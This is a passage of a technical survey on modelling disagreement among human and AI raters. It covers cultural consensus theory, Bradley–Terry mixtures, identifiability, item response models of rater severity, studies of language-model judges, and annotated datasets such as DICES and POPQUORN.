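Anthropologists faced a version of this problem when they interviewed people about local beliefs. They wanted to know what a community believes and how well each informant knows it, without an answer key. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney and colleagues developed in the 1980s, treats the shared belief as the hidden answer. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, describes the calculation. A table records how often each pair of respondents agrees, and the table's main pattern gives each person a "competence" score. The consensus answer to each question is an average of people's answers, weighted by competence.

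The theory includes a test of whether people share a single culture. If they do, the agreement between any two of them, corrected for chance, is roughly the product of their competences, and a single pattern explains most of the table of pairwise agreements. Researchers divide the table's largest eigenvalue by its second largest and conventionally accept a single culture if the ratio is at least 3.

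This is a weak test in both directions. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios for eight datasets, four of them below 3. Two of those four were quizzes about US state capitals, where every question has one right answer. The ratio can also be high when the population is split. If 80 people from one culture and 20 from another answer yes/no questions without error, and the two groups agree only as often as chance would predict, the two largest eigenvalues are 80 and 20. The ratio is then 4, so the population passes as one culture.

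Researchers have begun to apply the test to simulated people. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), two language models each played four personas from each of 20 countries and answered moral dilemmas. The median ratio was above 22 for both models, and every country passed. The paper presents this as a sign that the panels were coherent. The high ratios also reflect how rarely the personas disagreed, since all four gave the same answer to about nine in ten dilemmas.

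Later versions of the theory allow several cultures, each with its own answers. Competence then means knowing the answers of one's own culture, so a well-informed member of a minority can score highly. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes a version by Anders and colleagues that also estimates each question's difficulty and how each person uses the response scale. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) applies the same approach to views on AI.

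Unlike NUTMEG, these models infer who belongs to which group. They can do so because members of a group agree with each other more often than they would if their differences from the majority were independent errors. In the joke example, two careful members of the minority each differ from the majority on 30% of jokes, yet always agree with each other. With independent errors, they would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

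### Sorting raters into types

Comparisons of chatbot answers often have no answer key, even within a culture. Two people who both like short answers will still sometimes choose differently. The standard way to represent both types and chance is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, in which each type k has its own scores r_k and makes up a share w_k of the raters. The probability of everything one rater chose is:

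sum over k of w_k × product over the rater's comparisons of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected)]))

The product sits inside the sum because a rater stays the same type from one comparison to the next. Ordinary reward modelling is the special case with one type. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that a single reward model can recover the preferences of one rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

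EM can fit the mixture too. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a version that trains a separate language model for each type, but the steps are the same with reward scores:

1. Choose starting scores for each type, for example by grouping raters with a simple clustering method.
2. For each rater, multiply each type's share by the probability that this type would have made all of the rater's choices. Rescale the results to add up to one. These are the probabilities that the rater belongs to each type.
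3. Set each type's share to the average of those probabilities. Then refit each type's scores to everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater by the probability of belonging to that type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until little changes.

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, one of which picks the shorter answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. Picking the shorter answer in three comparisons out of four is 16 times as likely for a rater of the first type, so a rater who does this has a 94% chance of belonging to that type. In step 3, this rater's choices count 0.94 towards the first type's scores and 0.06 towards the second's. If the rater had made only one comparison and picked the shorter answer, the probability would be 80%.

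EM cannot separate the two types if they start with identical scores. Each rater's probabilities of belonging to each type then equal the types' shares, so refitting gives identical scores again. Even with a better start, EM can settle on a poor solution, as Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers also have to choose the number of types. Adding a type never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so they usually test on held-back comparisons or penalise extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty, favours adding a second type for 50 fixed answers and 1,000 raters only if it raises the log-likelihood by about 173. Chidambaram and colleagues treat the number of types as a setting to tune, and say that preferences most likely vary along a continuum. If so, more data will tend to justify more types, and finding that four types fit best doesn't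 mean that four kinds of people exist.

Another approach is to group the raters first and fit the scores afterwards. With 50 answers there are 1,225 possible pairs, and each rater sees only a few, so comparing raters on individual pairs is too noisy. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, reduced each rater's data to 50 numbers, the wins minus losses for each answer, and clustered raters on those. They proved that with about as many raters as answers, each rater needs to make on the order of r² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where r is the number of types. But the method requires raters to judge the same answers. In chatbot data, people often write their own prompts, so the model must find something the prompts have in common before it can group the raters.

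### One answer per rater cannot separate types from chance

These methods all need several answers from the same person. Suppose that each rater makes one comparison and 60% choose answer A. It could be that 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or that everyone is identical and picks A with probability 0.6. Both populations produce the same data, so collecting more votes, with one per rater, could not distinguish them. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability.

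Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes firm preferences from random choice. People with firm preferences give the same answer both times, while people who randomly choose one option with 60% probability and the other with 40% repeat their answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Real populations are usually somewhere in between, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives a formula for them. The rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, is exactly half the "persistent disagreement", which is the variance between raters in their average answer when A counts as +1 and B as −1. In the 60/40 example, different raters disagree 48% of the time either way. The difference is 0.48 with firm preferences and zero with random choice. If half the raters pick A 90% of the time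 and the other half 30%, the overall split is still 60/40, but raters contradict themselves 30% of the time and the difference is 0.18.

A third explanation is that many raters had no preference and chose only because the form required it. If people without a preference pick at random, a 60/40 split is possible with as many as 80% of raters indifferent and the other 20% all preferring A. Letting raters say "no preference" reveals this, but asking twice doesn't, because an indifferent person and a person with a weak, unreliable preference can both contradict themselves. Saravanan and colleagues prove that neither repeated questions nor an option to abstain is enough alone, but that together they determine all three quantities.

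If raters disagree at random, it makes sense for a developer to average the disagreement away. If the disagreement is persistent, the developer might personalise the model, and if raters are indifferent or can't compare the answers, a better question may help. In simulations where all three situations produced the same votes, a rule that used only ordinary votes chose among these remedies little better than chance. A rule that also used repeats and abstentions chose reliably, but it needed up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 votes with an abstain option for each question, on top of 512 ordinary votes. That is far more than anyone collects for a typical prompt. A developer could more realistically estimate the average amount of persistent disagreement across many prompts.

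I would be cautious about applying the formula directly to people, because it assumes that, given a rater's type, their second answer is independent of their first.

A rater who remembers their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, which would make a passing whim look like a firm preference. Persistent disagreement can also come from a rater misreading the instructions the same way every time, rather than from a difference in values. Repeating the question to an AI judge can't replace repeating it to human raters, because the judge's consistency doesn't show how people disagree.

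### What pairwise votes alone can reveal

Anonymous votes on many pairs contain more information than votes on one pair. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers exactly two types of rater, each following the Bradley–Terry formula over at least five items. It proves that the win rates almost always determine each type's scores and its share of the raters, even if no one knows which votes came from the same person.

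This is plausible because five items give more equations than unknowns. They form ten pairs, so there are ten win rates, and the nine unknowns are four score gaps for each of the two types plus the size of one type. With four items, there are only six win rates, which are too few to determine the seven unknowns.

The result has limited practical use. It assumes unlimited data, and the types can be separated only because a blend of two Bradley–Terry curves has a slightly different shape from a single curve. If real raters depart even slightly from the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted types could be artefacts of that departure.

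"Almost always" also excludes the important case where two groups of raters have exactly opposite preferences. Suppose 60% of raters like long answers and 40% dislike them equally strongly. For any pair, if p is the chance that someone in the larger group picks the longer answer, the overall share of votes for it is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.2p + 0.4. A population in which 20% like long answers and 80% choose at random gives the same share for every pair. Chidambaram and colleagues use the evenly split version, where every comparison comes out 50/50, to prove that single pairwise votes can't identify the distribution of preferences in general. The two theorems are compatible because exact opposites are mathematically rare, but near-opposites would be very hard to detect with a realistic amount of data.

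A model that isn't identifiable can still make good predictions, but its explanations may be wrong. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) gives an example with two car buyers and two cars. Two sets of parameters predict the buyers' choices equally well, but one implies that richer people prefer cheaper cars and the other implies the opposite. Fitting rater types and then describing what each type "wants" carries the same risk.

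### Asking for the best of three

Chidambaram and colleagues propose showing each rater three answers instead of two and asking for the best. Suppose half of raters strongly like length and half strongly dislike it. If they compare a short, a medium and a long answer in pairs, every pair splits 50/50, just as if everyone were choosing at random. But when they see all three together, hardly anyone picks the medium answer. If moving one step in length changes the score by 3, the long and short answers get about 48% each and the medium one about 5%. Random choice would give each a third.

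They use a 2012 result from econometrics to show that one such choice per rater, from unlimited raters, determines the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires that scores are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, that those features vary enough, and that the answers raters see are unrelated to their tastes.

They tested the idea on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. For both opposites, the best model trained on three-way choices predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. For the third personality, models trained on pairs did slightly better, at 65% against 63%. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%, so three-way choices closed only part of the gap. In another test, simulated users from four countries each answered 32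 questions. Four specialised models averaged 73.5% accuracy, against 73.0% for one ordinary model, but the specialised models separated preferred from rejected answers by wider margins.

Three-way choices can also miss which tastes go together. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, describe two populations ranking four items:

| | Half the raters | The other half |
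|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Population 2 | b, a, c, d | a, b, d, c |

For any three of the items, each ranking is equally common in both populations. But people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in population 1, and prefer d to c in population 2. (The 2012 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that answers have known, widely varying features, instead of being four fixed items.) Linking each person's vote on a and b to their vote on c and d would distinguish the populations. Oh and Shah prove that a few linked comparisons per rater are enough to recover the types if the types differ sufficiently, though the number of raters required grows with the cube of the number of items.

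### How many repeats are enough

People choose more consistently when they have more at stake, so asking them the same question repeatedly can also show how much they care, which single comparisons could not do in the Pell Grant example. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many times each person must repeat a comparison before a developer can rank language models by average utility.

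The obvious method estimates each person's utility gap from their repeated answers, caps the estimate at the largest possible value, and averages across people. Capping biases the estimates of strong preferences downward, and adding more people doesn't remove that bias. The number of repeats needed per person grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models, so halving Δ quadruples it. Aiyer and Shao correct the bias with methods that need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, so halving Δ adds a fixed number. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, although one of theirs uses only a constant number of repeats on average.

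The correction still assumes that people answer independently each time and that the developer knows how consistently they choose. Existing data also fall well short of what the correction needs. An early Chatbot Arena release had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user, and those were not repeats of the same comparison.

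## Item response models: severity, consistency and taste

Two raters can agree about which of two jokes is more offensive and still label them differently, because one has a higher bar for calling a joke offensive. A model that sorts raters into types could put these two in separate groups, even though they rank every joke in the same order. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for scoring exams, handles this case by describing each rater with numbers on a continuous scale. The most commonly used of these numbers can't represent a difference in taste, but some of the others can.

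### From exam questions to raters

The simplest IRT model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, describes a student answering an exam question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ability − difficulty]))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, with a student and a question in place of two competing answers. A student whose ability is 1 above the question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time. When the model is applied to ratings, the chatbot's answer replaces the student and the rater replaces the question. Ability becomes the quality of the answer, and difficulty becomes how hard it is to get a "yes" from this rater.

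Most rating scales have more than two levels. The graded-response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, gives each rater a threshold b for every level k above the lowest, plus a number a for how consistently the rater's judgments follow quality:

P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × [quality − b_k]))

Suppose a rater's threshold for giving "4 or higher" is 1. If the rater's consistency, a, is 2, an answer of quality 2 gets at least a 4 in 88% of cases and an answer of quality 0 does in 12%. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so it is much harder to infer an answer's quality from the rater's score.

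Raters often answer several questions about each item, such as whether it is accurate and whether it is polite. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to John Linacre's work of 1989, puts items, questions and raters on one scale. It describes the choice between a rating of k and the rating just below it:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = item score − question difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

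For example, suppose the three terms other than severity sum to 0.5. A rater with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 1.5, so gives the higher of the two ratings with probability 0.82. A rater with a severity of +1 has log-odds of −0.5 and gives the higher rating with probability 0.38.

A more severe rater is always more reluctant to give high ratings. A severe essay marker therefore gives low marks, while a severe rater on a scale where higher ratings mean "more hateful" flags less content.

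The many-facet model has no equivalent of a, the consistency number. Researchers in the Rasch tradition leave it out on purpose because they want a scale that works the same way whoever does the rating. They use one curve for everyone and treat a bad fit as evidence of a problem with the rater or the questions.

### Severity cancels in a comparison

Severity matters when different people score different items. If the lenient rater above scores one of two equally good answers and the severe rater scores the other, the first answer gets the higher rating 82% of the time and the second gets it 38% of the time. A single AI judge largely avoids this problem because it scores every answer, which is an advantage over a crowd in which each person sees only a few items.

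When one rater compares two items, however, the rater's severity affects both equally and cancels out. For example, if answer A's score is 1 higher than answer B's on a yes/no question, a lenient rater might say yes to A 88% of the time and to B 73% of the time, and a severe rater 50% and 27%. But when either rater says yes to exactly one of the two answers, that answer is A 73% of the time, which is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of 1. So if one person reliably prefers A and another reliably prefers B, differences in severity can't explain the disagreement.

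Differences in consistency also don't explain why some raters prefer A and others prefer B. As with a reliability number in a reward model, every rater still leans towards A unless their number is negative. A negative number reverses all of a rater's preferences at once, which fits someone who misread the scale better than someone with different tastes.

A model can also give each rater a separate set of category thresholds. *VetScore* (2026) does this for annotators who rated how much harm a claim in veterinary advice could do. One annotator might save the top score for extreme cases while another uses it freely. The annotators' thresholds differed substantially, but under this model each annotator still tends to give more harmful claims higher scores.

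Raters who make opposite choices must value different things. A model can represent this by scoring answers on several dimensions and giving each rater a weight for each dimension. Suppose the bare answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" scores 2 for brevity and 0 for caution, while a version that advises checking recent sources scores 0 and 2. For a rater with weights of 1 for brevity and 0.3 for caution, the bare answer leads by 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the rater picks it 80% of the time. With these weights swapped, a rater picks it 20% of the time.

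With a fixed weight on length, a rater always wants more of it or always wants less. Many people want a medium amount. An ideal-point model gives each rater a most-preferred position z, and an answer at position x loses value with its squared distance from z. Political scientists use such models to place legislators on a left–right line from their votes, and some reward models build in the same idea. Expanding the square shows how it relates to weights:

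−(x − z)² = −x² + 2zx − z²

The first term is a penalty on extremes that all raters share, and the middle term is a personal weight on x. The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in a comparison just as severity does. A comparison between a 50-word answer and a 150-word one therefore shows only which side of 100 words a rater's ideal length probably lies on, and it takes several comparisons to locate the ideal more precisely.

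An interaction term, intermediate between severity and taste, lets a rater's severity differ from one kind of item to another. Psychometricians call this differential rater functioning. The difference in severity doesn't cancel when a rater compares two items of different kinds.

| What the model gives each rater | What it captures | Can it make two raters reliably prefer opposite items? |
|---|---|---|
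| Severity | Overall bar for a higher rating | No |
| Separate category thresholds | Use of the extremes and the middle of the scale | No |
| Consistency (if positive) | How closely ratings follow the shared scores | No |
| Interaction with the kind of item | A different bar for different content | Yes, if the items are of different kinds |
| Weights on several dimensions | What the rater values | Yes |
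| Ideal point | How much of something the rater wants | Yes |

### A corpus built to measure severity

The largest test of these models on online speech is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and recruited 11,143 American crowdworkers to rate them. The crowdworkers answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. A many-facet model then combined the answers into one score per comment, on a scale from supportive speech to calls for mass killing.

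Each person rated 26 comments, including six from a small reference set that linked all the raters. Without such links, severity is not identifiable. If a rater saw only comments that nobody else saw, adding 1 to that rater's severity and to each of those comments' scores would leave every probability unchanged. The same ratings could come from a tolerant rater with hateful comments or a strict rater with mild ones.

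Kennedy and colleagues report that the design estimated rater severity with a reliability of 94%, which means that nearly all the variation in the estimates reflects real differences between raters rather than estimation error. They also conclude that raters don't need to agree, which many dataset builders would find odd. Two people with very different severities should give the same comment different ratings, and each only needs to be consistent.

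In these models, raters are consistent if their ratings follow the shared ordering of comments, and this affects who stays in the data. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter based on the infit statistic, which compares a rater's departures from the model with the amount expected by chance. The expected value is 1, and the filter excluded raters below 0.37 or above 1.9. Together with checks on speed, location, extreme severity and attention, it removed 24% of the raters. Like the accuracy estimates in Dawid and Skene's model, a high infit value can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with a different standard.

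An interaction term can capture some of these differences if researchers know which ones to test for. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), the same research group tested whether a rater's severity depends on whom a comment targets. After controlling for how hateful each comment was overall, they found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group.

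If a rater's severity depends on which group a comment is about, they can rank two comments in the opposite order from most people. Suppose one comment has a hatefulness score of 1.0 and another, about a different group, has 0.8. Most people will tend to rate the first as more hateful, but a rater whose severity is 0.5 lower for the second group will tend to rate the second as more hateful. This may reflect a difference in values, or people may recognise coded insults about their own group that others miss.

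### Nine language models on the human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave language models the same questionnaire. Their main set had four closed models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and five open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5). To compare severities, they used 70 reference comments with more than 200 human ratings each. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the models' severities and category thresholds.

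All nine models had a lower severity than the median human rater, which in this paper, as in earlier work on the corpus, means that they flagged comments as hateful more readily. The estimates ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent ratings are therefore about three times GPT-5.4's. A panel of these nine models would not reproduce the human spread, even though they come from eight developers, because human raters fall on both sides of the median.

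Across a wider set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have higher severity (correlation 0.52), so stronger models may be closer to the human median. Severity also depends on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked the ten questions in reverse order, with genocide first, the four models with the lowest capability scores flagged significantly less. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of a higher rating fell by almost half. Asking one question at a time lowered MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03.

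The interaction terms show that a model's severity varies by question, so a developer couldn't correct it with a single shift in threshold. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. Chance would produce only about nine, even at p < 0.1, the loosest level that the paper marks. All nine models applied the summary label "hate speech" more readily than expected, yet they were generally more reluctant on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. One comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. People and models agreed that a comment about violence against disabled people was violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with only 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models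 read the severe questions literally and apply the general label to almost any negative language near a targeted identity, perhaps because of safety training.

The next analysis covered 14 target groups and used 5,990 comments. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 were significant. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. Comments about gay people generally had to be worse before the models flagged them. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to flag less than expected and the less capable ones tended to flag more.

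The earlier study of racial identity found that people have such sensitivities too, but theirs vary with who they are. A mixed panel therefore contains several patterns of sensitivity, while a single AI judge applies the same one to every comment.

The study also shows why agreement is a poor test of a rating scale. On a working scale, each step up should need a more hateful comment than the last. If the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" takes a less hateful comment than the step from "neither" to "agree", then "agree" is never the most likely response. The models' thresholds for these steps were out of order on the dehumanisation, violence and genocide questions. Yet the models agreed well with each other on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.70 for the human raters. Raters who all skip the middle options in the same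 way can agree closely while using a five-point scale as if it had only two points.

Part of the problem was the questionnaire. The corpus's creators had already reduced the genocide question to two options because people's thresholds were out of order too. But the models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions, so a developer who relied on agreement would have judged the models the better raters.

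The analysis models scale use and, through its interaction terms, some differences that resemble taste. It doesn't model differences in taste among people, because each comment has only one human score. Anyone who would rank the comments differently appears only as noise around that score.

### Severe judges can look the same on paper

The same problem appears in essay marking. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, each three times. The judges' correlations with the human scores were almost the same, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity differed. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below, a range of 219 points. Correlation could not have revealed this difference, because raising or lowering all of a judge's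 scores by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged.

On English essays marked by two trained human raters, the raters' average marks differed by about 1% of the score range, while the AI judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous judge of the Brazilian essays, but on the English ones it was stricter than the human raters and near the middle of the panel. Severity therefore depends on the task and is not a fixed trait of the judge.

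An AI judge's severity can also change when a developer updates the model. Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a school that switched versions would have seen scores drop suddenly even though the essays hadn't changed. Human raters also drift, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes, and testing programmes monitor them for it.

Calibrating each judge against 100 essays with human scores reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Much of the remaining error is not due to severity. In Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variation in scores, differences in overall severity account for 16.7%, and differences in how judges rate particular essays account for another 14.3%. The second figure reflects judges preferring different essays, beyond what chance variation in repeated scoring would produce. This is the study's closest measure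 of a difference in taste, but it compares judges rather than human raters, and the analysis doesn't explain what the judges value differently.

### Consistency, and the disagreement left over

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the graded-response model to test whether a judge is stable, meaning that its scoring barely changes when the prompt is slightly altered. They gave each of seven judges four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The model has separate thresholds and a separate consistency number for each version, but keeps the quality of each item the same across versions.

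None of the seven judges passed both of the paper's reliability tests on every criterion. More detailed instructions made judges less sensitive to wording but barely improved their ability to tell good items from bad ones. GPT-4o was usually steadier than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on text, but size did not help on images.

This part of the method models only the judge's scale use and consistency, so a judge with unusual tastes would pass if it applied them steadily. The second part compares judges with people, partly by measuring the distance between the distributions of quality estimated from the judge's ratings and from the human ratings. That distance ignores which item received which score. If the scores were spread symmetrically, a judge that ranked every item in reverse order could match the human distribution perfectly. Choi and colleagues also report item-by-item correlations, which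 would expose such a judge. These were only 0.2 to 0.5 on the text tasks and close to zero on the image tasks.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) examine what a many-facet model leaves unexplained in ratings in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They used 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, and collected the same ratings from 17 open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters. They fitted one many-facet model to the human ratings and another to the AI ratings. For each summary and dimension, they then calculated "residual hardness", the average gap between the ratings a panel gave and the ratings its many-facet model predicted.

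The human and AI panels agreed moderately about quality (rank correlation 0.37) but hardly at all about which cases were hard (0.09). Restricting the panels to the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for hardness at 0.09. The AI judges had more trouble than people checking a summary against its source, and less trouble rating coherence.

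Taste could produce residual hardness, but so could error or flaws in the fitted model, and Cong and colleagues note that the measure can't separate these causes. Still, the low correlation suggests that disagreement among several AI judges may be a poor guide to where people would disagree, at least on these summaries, where the two kinds of disagreement mostly occurred in different places.

### Correcting scores rater by rater

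A developer can also use these ideas to adjust a reward model. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's comparisons and predicts each person's rating on a 0–100 scale as:

rating = slope × reward + offset

Each rater has a separate slope and offset. The offset works like severity with the sign reversed, and the slope describes how much of the scale the rater uses.

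Most people give too few ratings to pin down two numbers. Raj therefore uses shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimates towards the population average. The weight on a rater's own estimate is:

variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of this rater's estimate)

Suppose the average offset is 60 and one rater's few ratings give an estimate of 80. If the variance of offsets between raters equals the sampling variance of that estimate, the estimate gets a weight of 0.5 and the corrected offset is 70. With four times as many ratings, the sampling variance falls to a quarter, the weight rises to 0.8 and the corrected offset becomes 76.

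On ratings from 1,394 participants in PRISM, this reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%). Separate estimates without shrinkage reduced it to 23.7. On a second dataset, of ratings of how harmful content is, the reduction was 9.7%. Most of the PRISM gain came from the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.5% on their own, compared with 0.7% for slopes alone.

PEBS models only how each rater uses the rating scale. Raj proves that any correction with a positive slope leaves a rater's predicted ordering of responses unchanged. The share of preferences predicted correctly was 68.34% with and without the personal corrections. If the shared reward model ranks the wrong answer first for someone, PEBS will still rank it first, even though it predicts that person's ratings more accurately.

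Raj also reports that new models trained on comparisons relabelled with the corrected scores were more accurate on unseen users' preferences, by 9 points for one model and 13 for another. But for any one rater, the uncorrected scores would nearly always have produced the same labels. The gain may therefore come from relabelling with a reward model rather than from the correction. A comparison with models trained on labels from the uncorrected scores would show whether it does.

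The correction improved predictions for 72% of raters and worsened them for 28%. With only three ratings per person, it did worse than a single correction for the whole population. It pulls estimates for people with few ratings hardest towards the average, and Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters, who may be overrepresented among them. Demographics would not replace the missing ratings. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, including age, education and politics, only gender was clearly related to how people used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

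## Surveys and rating datasets: do raters fall into stable groups?

Raj found that demographics explain little about how people use a rating scale, but they might explain more about what people prefer. Testing this requires data that identify who gave each rating. Ideally, several people would also rate the same item, since when two people rate different answers, we can't tell whether their scores differ because of the people or the answers.

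Four public datasets identify their raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, which includes ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite emails are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, the source of the South African example, in which people rate answers in their own conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, in which people choose among four chatbot answers.

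| Dataset | Items | Raters | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 in the US, 104 after screening | All of them |
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 173 in the US and India | 60–70 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 in the US | 8.7 on average |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 in the US | 6.7 on average |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 1 |
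| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | People in five countries | At least 10 for 2,582 sets of answers |

DICES, POPQUORN and part of Community Alignment directly show disagreement between raters, but PRISM doesn't, because participants wrote their own prompts and nobody else rated the replies.

### Chatbot safety

In the DICES conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters then answered 16 or 24 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems in the chatbot's last reply. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe". In the set of 350 conversations, just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

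In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user came back. Of 104 raters, 61 judged this unsafe and 35 judged it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% judged it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. With groups this small, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, and the researchers picked this conversation to illustrate a difference.

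Homan and colleagues then analysed 101,286 verdicts from 252 raters on all 1,340 conversations. Their statistical model assigns each rater a tendency to say "unsafe" and each conversation a level of risk, and estimates how far demographics account for the differences. Race had no clear effect alone, but it did in combination with gender. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to give a verdict other than "safe". Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. It reports in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts and in another that younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones.

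Some of the most striking estimates rest on very few people. Homan and colleagues estimate that the chance of an Indigenous rater saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rose by 11 points, but there were only ten Indigenous raters. They also estimate that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education had 3.12 times the odds of White raters of calling content unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference.

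Race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection together explain 28.1% of the variation. It is hard to say how much of this is due to demographics, since the round had the largest effect, probably in part because the last round included more unsafe conversations. Letting the effect of race vary with the other factors raised the total only to 29.7%.

In a model without demographics, each rater's general tendency and each conversation's level of risk explain 58.8% of the variation. Adding demographics and the round of collection raises this to 60.4%, so demographics add very little once a developer has a rater's own record.

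Screening raters may also have hidden some disagreement. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 people as unreliable, after inspecting each person's answers by hand. One warning sign was disagreeing unusually often with everyone else. A careful rater from a small minority could trigger that warning, just as such a rater could get a low accuracy estimate from Dawid and Skene's method.

### Offensiveness and politeness

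Pei and Jurgens recruited a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Each person rated 50 items from 1 to 5. Agreement was low for offensiveness (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29) and somewhat higher for politeness (0.43).

For the same comment, Black raters gave offensiveness scores 0.29 points higher on average than White raters did. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Offensiveness scores did not differ significantly between men and women or across education levels. However, college graduates gave the same email politeness scores 0.15 points lower than people whose education ended at high school.

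Some of these gaps may reflect how people use the scale. Black raters and people in their early sixties gave higher scores than their comparison groups for both offensiveness and politeness. A general habit of choosing higher numbers would produce both results, but it wouldn't explain every gap. Hispanic raters scored comments 0.41 points less offensive than Asian raters did, but the two groups' politeness scores were about the same.

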